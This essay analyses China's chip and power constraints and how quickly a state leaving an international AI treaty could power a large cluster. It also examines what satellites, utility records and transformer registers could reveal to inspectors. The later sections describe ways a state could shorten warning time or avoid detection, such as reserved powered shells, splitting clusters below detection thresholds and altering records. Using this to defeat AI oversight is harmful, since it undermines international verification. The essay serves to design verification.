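Chinese companies complain more about chips than about power. Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026) reports that the internet company Tencent spent 79 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, hardly more than the year before and less than planned, because it couldn't get enough advanced chips. In *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*, Sun quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage. The shortage continued into 2026, although Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* reports that the company expected more domestic chips in the second half of the year.

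Few of them mention electricity. Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China* reports that Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, called energy a "solved problem" after taking colleagues to meet AI businesses in Shanghai. By 2026 Chinese AI developers had also adapted to having fewer chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an observer at that year's World AI Conference describes the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though developers still want more high-end chips.

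Yet many Chinese data centers are nearly idle. Local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and up to 80% of the new computing capacity was reportedly unused, according to TechRadar. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* finds that some data centers in western China still run at 20–30% of capacity, although the official goal is more than 60%.

A country can be short of chips and still have idle data centers. Officials often built the centers before they had customers. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) describes local governments that gave little thought to how the sites would operate, and tacit orders to favor domestic chips. The western sites are also far from most users and lack fiber-optic cables and skilled staff. A company that wants to train a large model needs tens of thousands of good chips of one kind in one network, and it can't assemble that from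 small, mismatched collections in different provinces. None of these accounts lists a lack of electricity as a cause.

The idle sites would be useful to a state in a hurry because they already have power. China had about 34 gigawatts of data-center capacity in March 2026, according to S&P Global, and 1% of that would be enough for a first cluster of 100,000 current chips. The buildings are less suitable, because Huawei's new cabinet needs up to 100 kilowatts and many older data centers provide around 10 kilowatts per rack. Crews would have to replace the cooling and much of the wiring. The spare capacity is also spread over many sites.

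New Chinese data centers also fill gradually. GDS Holdings (2026), a large Chinese operator, delivers capacity up to a year after a customer books it, and assumes the customer then takes about another year to move in. Its chairman, William Huang, told investors that domestic chip supply was catching up after several slow quarters. The company's forecast for 2026 assumed no imported chips, according to Mingtiandi.

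Huang also described a power quota that needs approval from the local, provincial and central governments in turn, and said officials have become selective about who gets one. A private company in China may therefore have to wait for permission to use electricity even where the grid has plenty.

### The power that a year's chips would need

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 430,000 of the 2026 chips are the older Ascend 910C, and the rest are versions of the Ascend 950. Counting the whole site's power use, each 910C needs about 2.1 kilowatts and each 950 needs up to 2.5.

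430,000 × 2.1 kW + 1,070,000 × 2.5 kW ≈ 3.6 GW

That is about 7% of last year's growth in China's peak demand.

Other Chinese makers raise the total. Chinese companies supplied 1.64 million of the roughly 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese accelerators grew by 83%, they would reach 3 million chips, which would need 7.5 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the other companies' chips are smaller than Huawei's.

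Nvidia's output is much larger. Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each needed 3.2 kilowatts, as a GB300 does, they would draw about 19 gigawatts, more than the 16 gigawatts of data centers that Sightline expected to open worldwide that year. The comparison is rough, since some new chips replace old ones and SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline's counts are too low. But it helps explain why companies lack power where they can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and lack chips elsewhere.

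The estimate for Huawei could be too high. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, or single pieces of silicon, in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each contain two computing dies, so the plan would yield only about 800,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal has since reported a target of 1.5 million finished chips, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. If the lower figure were right, Huawei's chips would need about half as much power.

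Memory limits production. AI accelerators work best with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would soon have more than enough capacity to make them. But according to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which makes them less useful for some work, and the rest depend on smuggled memory and a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out this year. If an embargo stopped the smuggling after China left a treaty, Huawei could at first make only about 20,000 chips a month with HBM.

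### Two views of the tightest limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. It argues that the largest cloud companies can't get enough power even for the chips they already own. US generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but CSIS estimates that firm capacity has not grown and may have fallen.

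The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, takes nearly the opposite view in *Why America Wins*. It estimates that the US had about five times as many advanced chips as China in 2024 and expects that ratio to last through 2027. It accepts that China has a big advantage in energy but argues that the need for energy is "downstream of the need for AI chips". On this view, China's energy surplus matters little in 2027 and 2028 but could matter a great deal in the 2030s.

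CSIS and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about the US, where the AI Futures Project expects companies to find enough power. Nadella's warehouse and the Santa Clara buildings support CSIS's view. But the power shortage has so far only delayed American companies. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts within thirteen months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and by December 2025 it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

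For China, the evidence from 2026 supports the AI Futures Project, whose expectation for the 2030s is also plausible. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 could equal 12–18 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 14 to 20 times the 2026 figure of 880,000. If each unit of computing needed half as much electricity by then, a year's chips would draw about 25 to 37 gigawatts, which is half to three quarters of the current annual growth in China's peak demand. A state that left a treaty in 2030 might then struggle to power all its chips, though not the first 100,000.

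### A worked timeline

The following figures are illustrative. A state leaves the treaty in month 0 and immediately starts making chips. Finished chips arrive from the start of month 6 at a rate of 50,000 a month, and each needs 1.5 kilowatts, so demand for power grows by

50,000 × 1.5 kW = 75 MW a month

Six months is a reasonable start-up time if the factories are intact. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a silicon wafer to finishing a chip. JP Morgan estimates that the process takes about eight months at SMIC and three at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. The rate of 50,000 a month is two fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output in 2026.

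Suppose the state adds transformers at an existing substation, and they start working at the beginning of month 9. By then, 150,000 chips have arrived. They need 225 megawatts, and the first to arrive have waited three months for power. The table repeats the calculation for other sources of power, and for a state that makes chips five times as fast.

| Power supply | Power arrives | Longest wait | Chips waiting at 50,000 a month | Chips waiting at 250,000 a month |
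|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site already powered | Month 0 | None | None | None |
| New transformers at an existing substation | Month 9 | 3 months | 150,000 (225 MW) | 750,000 (1,125 MW) |
| New site, at Abilene's pace | Month 13 | 7 months | 350,000 (525 MW) | 1,750,000 (2,625 MW) |
| New combined-cycle gas plant with priority | Month 24 | 18 months | 900,000 (1,350 MW) | 4,500,000 (6,750 MW) |

At the slow end of the range, adding transformers would take until month 9, close to the eight months at Colossus 2. Without priority, the gas plant would take about seven years, and the state's factories would make 3.9 million chips before the power arrived.

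Power also comes in stages, which the table leaves out. Abilene's first 147 megawatts would power only 98,000 of the 350,000 chips waiting in month 13. But at a site that already has power, the substation would be ready six months before the first chip arrived.

### Where the answer changes

Some of the waiting costs nothing. Workers need about three months to install chips at a Chinese site, and they can do most of that before the main supply is live. In the example with new transformers, the first chips arrive in month 6 and are ready in month 9, just as the power comes on. A cluster of *N* chips, at a production rate of *r* a month, is therefore ready for power at

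month 6 + *N* ÷ *r* + 3

Power arrives last only if it takes longer than this.

| Cluster | 50,000 chips a month | 250,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Month 11 | Month 9.4 |
| 1,000,000 chips | Month 29 | Month 13 |

A first cluster of 100,000 chips would take eleven months to produce and install. New transformers at an existing substation take four to nine months, so the chips would arrive last. A new 220-kilovolt substation takes 12 to 18 months, so the cluster would wait one to seven months for it. Making chips five times as fast would hardly matter, because start-up and installation take nine of the eleven months.

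For a million chips, the production rate matters much more. At 50,000 a month, the last chips are ready in month 29, and even a new gas plant could be running by then. The first chips would be ready well over a year before that plant, so a sensible government would put them in sites that already had power and save the new site for later production. At 250,000 a month, the site would need 1.5 gigawatts by month 13. Abilene had a tenth of that after thirteen months, so a single site of this size would probably not have enough power in time.

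But 250,000 chips a month is twice Huawei's estimated output in 2026, and about what all Chinese makers together would produce if TrendForce's forecast held for each of them. Without a large stock of memory, no Chinese company could reach that rate within a year or two of China leaving a treaty.

If chip production were slower, a quickly built new substation would be ready in time for the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be ready in month 13 if the factories needed eight months to deliver the first chips, or in month 14 if Huawei could make only 20,000 chips a month with Chinese memory.

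The building could also be ready last. If it took a year, as GDS allows, and the three months of installation could start only then, the cluster would open in month 15 whether the substation was ready in month 9 or month 14. The state would lose most of the gain from a fast substation unless it used an existing building or put up a simple one quickly.

### Less efficient chips

Using chips that need more power increases the megawatts needed for the waiting chips, but not how many months they wait. At the 2.5 kilowatts of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the 150,000 chips waiting in month 9 would need 375 megawatts instead of 225. The substation would need two 240 MVA transformers instead of one, which crews can install at the same time.

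Weak chips matter more if the state wants a given amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's latest chip, the B300, is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at low-precision arithmetic. To match 100,000 B300s, a state would need 675,000 Ascend 950s and about 1.7 gigawatts instead of 0.32. At 50,000 a month, the chips alone would take more than a year to make, and the cluster would be ready for power in the second half of month 22. The state would therefore have another 11 or 12 months to provide the extra power, which is enough time for a large new substation.

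The ratio depends on the work. Some AI computing is limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory, and there the B300 is only twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT. Matching 100,000 B300s would then take 200,000 Huawei chips and 500 megawatts, and the cluster would be ready in month 13. If the state had no suitable substation, power could still arrive last.

China's government seems to treat the extra electricity as a cost rather than a shortage. Since November 2025, data centers that use domestic chips have been eligible for subsidies of up to half their power bills, The Strategist reports. The government also plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*. But the head of SMIC has warned that companies have not fully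 thought through how they will use so much new capacity, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Several linked sites

A state that made 250,000 chips a month could use ten 150-megawatt sites instead of waiting for one 1.5-gigawatt site. Each could draw on an existing substation with room for another transformer, and crews could work on all ten at once. If the slowest were ready in month 9, the chips would again be last, because the millionth would not be installed until month 13. China has hundreds of large data centers and many industrial substations, so ten suitable sites are much easier to find than a single site with 1.5 gigawatts available.

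Spreading chips across several sites works well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a model and the sites hardly need to communicate. Training a single model this way is harder, because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly and the links between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Software can reduce this traffic by letting each site work longer before it shares its results, though the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing. CSIS expects further progress on training across several data centers.

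Huawei's newest system connects 8,192 chips in one fast network, so a site with 100,000 chips would hold twelve such systems. Most of the heavy communication could stay inside a site. But Epoch AI points out that systems this large already slow down when distant chips exchange data, and that Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers.

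China also has a poor record of linking data centers. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program aimed to create one national computing network, but The Strategist finds that incompatible chips and weak data connections have prevented it. A government could avoid the incompatibility by using one kind of chip at all ten sites. It would still have to lay fiber to any remote sites, and finish that by month 13 too.

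## Preparing before withdrawal, and what inspectors could see

The waits for power are part of a treaty's warning time, the months between the first sign that a state is leaving and the day it switches on a large cluster. Other states could use those months to negotiate, impose sanctions or build clusters of their own. The warning time also depends on how much notice the leaving state must give and how much of the work it has already done.

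### Withdrawal terms in two published drafts

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like today's methods. An accompanying treaty draft lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those 12 months, the state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes giving up its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable.

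Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose nearly identical terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A council led by the US and China would oversee the removal. A state that left and then tried to build superintelligence could face cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware.

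Existing treaties require less. The notice period is 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year under the Outer Space Treaty, and Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for making a state dismantle equipment when it withdraws. They concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, because sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires three months' notice, but in 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice, claiming it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

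Scher and colleagues don't claim expertise in withdrawal terms, and at least one of them has little confidence in the terms. They expect few states to want to leave, since outsiders would lose access to AI chips. This deters China less, because it makes its own chips. They also mention tougher barriers, such as switches that let the US and China shut down each other's clusters, or moving important AI infrastructure to third countries. If the infrastructure were abroad, a state that left would also need a new power supply at home.

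A state that obeyed either draft would leave with no AI chips and no way to make advanced ones, so its power supply would hardly matter for years. Power would matter if the state kept its chip factories, hid a stock of chips or belonged to a treaty with weaker terms. Inspectors might not be able to tell which case applies. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so China could block an inspection on its own territory.

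### Twelve months against known building times

Both withdrawal articles require the state to remove chipmaking equipment, but neither mentions substations or buildings. A state could therefore work on its power supply openly during the notice period. The table shows when different projects would finish if they began on the day of notice. The times come from cases already described, except the 20 months that Epoch AI found one building took from foundation to operation. Each building at that site has about 79 megawatts of IT power.

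| Project | Time | Finished, relative to the end of the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| First Colossus, with rented generators | 4 months | 8 months before |
| New transformers at an existing substation, with priority | 4–9 months | 3–8 months before |
| First 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 | 8 months | 4 months before |
| First 147 megawatts at Abilene | 13 months | 1 month after |
| New 220-kilovolt substation in China | 12–18 months | 0–6 months after |
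| First part of the Hawesville smelter conversion (planned) | 15–21 months | 3–9 months after |
| The building that Epoch AI tracked | 20 months | 8 months after |
| Average US power transformer, mid-2025 | 29 months | 17 months after |
| Heavy-duty gas turbine ordered in July 2026 | 56 months | 44 months after |

The last two figures consist mostly of queue time, which a government could remove. Without that wait, 12 months' notice seems about long enough for a state to power a first cluster of 100,000 chips if it starts with a suitable building or substation, and somewhat too short if it starts with an empty field. Under the 90 days' notice required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, even the first Colossus would have been finished a month after the notice period ended.

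The state can also start before it gives notice. If the longest task takes *L* months and begins *s* months before the notice, it finishes *L* − *s* months after the notice. An 18-month substation begun six months early is ready 12 months after the notice, on the day the withdrawal takes effect. Other states have 12 months' warning, or 18 if they understand what the substation is for when work begins.

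Preparing power before withdrawal saves little time if the state still has to make its first 100,000 chips, which would take about eleven months including installation. But a state with a hidden stock of chips would need only about three months to install them, so having power ready could greatly shorten the warning time.

### Ordinary investments that shorten a later build

A government doesn't need a secret program to prepare for withdrawal, because companies and grid operators routinely buy, for reasons unrelated to a treaty, the things that take longest to obtain.

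| Asset | Ordinary reason to have it | Work left after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Powered shell | Renting it to a cloud company | Installing chips, about 3 months if the cooling is ready |
| Spare large transformer | Replacing one that fails | Transport and installation, 5–12 weeks |
| Substation with room for more transformers | Expected growth in local demand | Transformers and switchgear, 4–9 months |
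| Closed factory with a large connection | Attracting new industry | A data center and usually some transformers |

Powered shells save the most time, and they are cheap compared with the clusters they could hold, because computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's cost. Epoch AI's estimates for the site with the 20-month building imply a total cost of about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips needs 230 megawatts, so it would cost around $8.7 billion, of which the shell (the building, cooling and power supply) would be only about $1.7 billion. Shells also last far longer than the chips.

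Many substations have spare capacity even if they have no room for another transformer. Suppose a substation has two 240 MVA transformers so that either can supply the district if the other fails. In normal operation, half their combined capacity, about 228 megawatts, is unused. A government could use it to power about 70,000 GB300 chips or 90,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, if it were willing to shut them down whenever a transformer failed. It would need new cables and switchgear, but no new large transformer.

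A treaty could also create powered shells by accident. Inspectors who removed the chips from Huawei's data center at Horinger would leave behind a building with cooling and power for 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also let many large data centers keep running existing AI models under supervision. Those sites would need a full power supply for as long as the treaty lasted, and the state would still have it after leaving.

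### Why intent is hard to infer

An empty or half-used data center is weak evidence that a state plans to leave, since the US and China already have some for ordinary reasons. Spare transformers and half-filled substations are even more common.

Rare preparations are also hard to distinguish from many innocent projects. Suppose a country has 500 sites that could power a large cluster, and officials have reserved one for use after withdrawal. If analysts recognize such a site nine times out of ten but wrongly suspect one in ten of the others, they would probably flag the reserved site along with about 50 innocent ones. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so checking every flagged site could take two and a half years. Inspectors might still learn little, because the reserved site would contain no chips and break no rule.

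*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds a similar limit even at working data centers. Satellite images show roughly how large a data center is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but the same hardware can serve many purposes. But the report says that if developers could train a very large model only at a single site, an enormous data center would be strong evidence that somebody planned to train one. By the same reasoning, a three-gigawatt substation beside an empty hall would be more suspicious than ten 300-megawatt substations in ten industrial districts.

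Governments have dealt with ambiguous evidence before. In early 1963, negotiators for a nuclear test ban disagreed about inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The US wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from technical experts. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

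### What satellites can recognize

Satellites are good at finding large data centers that are finished or nearly finished, mainly because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate a site's total power capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

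Few people have tested how well detection works. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. A first cluster of 250 to 320 megawatts is far above that range, and a state would have to divide it among dozens of sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts.

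Power equipment seems harder to identify than data centers. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on satellite images of known infrastructure, in which each pixel covers 10 meters of ground. Each model's score combines precision, the share of its labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real examples it finds.

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

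Data centers scored 77.6%, but many of the classes for power equipment scored only 27.5–46.2%. These scores understate what inspectors could see, because commercial satellites take much sharper pictures that show individual transformers. But the test was also easier than a real search, because every image was centered on a real facility, while a treaty's inspectors would have to find such places among millions of ordinary buildings.

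Hiding a large cluster is still difficult. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminum smelters. They add that burying such a line would take a long time and be visible from above. On-site generators are also hard to hide, and campaigners have photographed xAI's turbines from the air. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. About a million of the 20.2 million AI chips they consider may have no traceable owner, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of such a cluster.

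The amount of warning an image gives depends on the stage of construction it shows. Land clearing at Colossus 2 began eight months before the first chips were running, but a newly delivered large transformer may be only four to eight weeks from carrying power. Heat appears only when the equipment starts working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images, with 3.5-meter pixels, that show when a data center goes into operation. The company sells them to investors who want to know whether a site has opened on time. Under a treaty, the same images could reveal that a supposedly empty hall was in use, but they would give no warning before it started operating.

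A powered shell also removes most of the earlier signs. The land clearing, transformers and perhaps cooling towers appear years before the withdrawal, when they are legal. After the withdrawal, the main outward signs would be trucks bringing servers and, some weeks later, heat.

Satellite images can also show whether a government or company is telling the truth about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with companies' announcements about the Colossus site in Memphis and a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It found inconsistencies between the announcements and the actual activity at the sites, and concluded that official timelines and permits aren't sufficient evidence on their own.

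### Utility records and transformer orders

A large data center stands out in a utility's records because few customers use 300 megawatts day and night, and most of those that do are smelters and other heavy industry. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data center. Many more customers use 10 megawatts, so a data center of that size is harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least that size worldwide, and the US also had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines.

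Utility records have two weaknesses. An unused powered shell consumes almost nothing, so only its connection agreement would show how much power it could draw. The records also belong to the utility, which in China is a state-owned company. A government planning to leave could alter them or supply its cluster from generators they don't cover.

Harack and colleagues nevertheless think that even rough data on electricity use could help reveal data centers that a state had failed to declare. But a detailed map of a power grid would also be valuable to a military planner. They suggest a secure computer system that compares one state's declaration with another's independent estimates without showing either side the other's data. Its answers could still leak information. The inspecting state might learn where all the largest loads are, and the inspected state might learn how much foreign intelligence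 agencies already know.

Suppliers' records could help inspectors before any equipment is installed, because the buyer has to order it first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using documents from data-center suppliers to find hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Inspectors could extend the idea to large transformers, each of which has a serial number and a test report and needs special transport.

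China would have to register several thousand transformers a year. If each new gigawatt of generation needs 3.35 GVA of step-up and transmission transformers, as in the US, adding 300 gigawatts a year would require about 1,000 GVA, or roughly 4,200 units of 240 MVA. A register of that length is manageable, but a first cluster needs only two of those units, and a state could order them for a real city substation and move them later. Inspectors would notice only if they checked where the transformers were as well as who had bought them.

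### Declaring equipment instead of limiting it

The main objection to including power equipment in a treaty is that everybody needs it. A limit low enough to prevent a 320-megawatt cluster would also prevent new steelworks, railways and city substations, and no large country would accept that. AI chips are much easier to control because they have fewer uses and very few makers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory for advanced AI chips and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. China is trying to build its own chip supply chain, but even that chain would be more concentrated than the world's transformer factories.

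The objection is convincing against limits, but a treaty could ask members to declare large power connections without restricting them. Each member might list every site able to draw more than 100 megawatts, with its transformer capacity, highest demand in the past year and purpose. It would also report new connections before construction. If a substation took 12 to 18 months to build, other states would then have up to that much warning, provided they understood what it was for. A false declaration could also give inspectors a specific reason to ask for a visit, for example if a site declared as a factory had the cooling plant of a data center.

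The threshold would be hard to choose. A state could divide a first cluster among four 80-megawatt sites and declare none of them, although training one model across all four would be harder. Lowering the threshold would add many factories that have nothing to do with AI. Declarations would work better against a cluster of a million chips, because few other projects need two or three gigawatts in one place. China might refuse to tell the US exactly how its largest sites get their power. But satellites already reveal much of that, and declaring only each site's location and total capacity would give away less than a full map of the grid.

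Inspectors would have to visit declared powered shells regularly, because a state could truthfully declare a hall empty and start filling it the day after giving notice. If inspectors came every month and installing the chips took three months, they would see the work at least two months before it was finished. A state that refused a visit would give other governments about as much warning.
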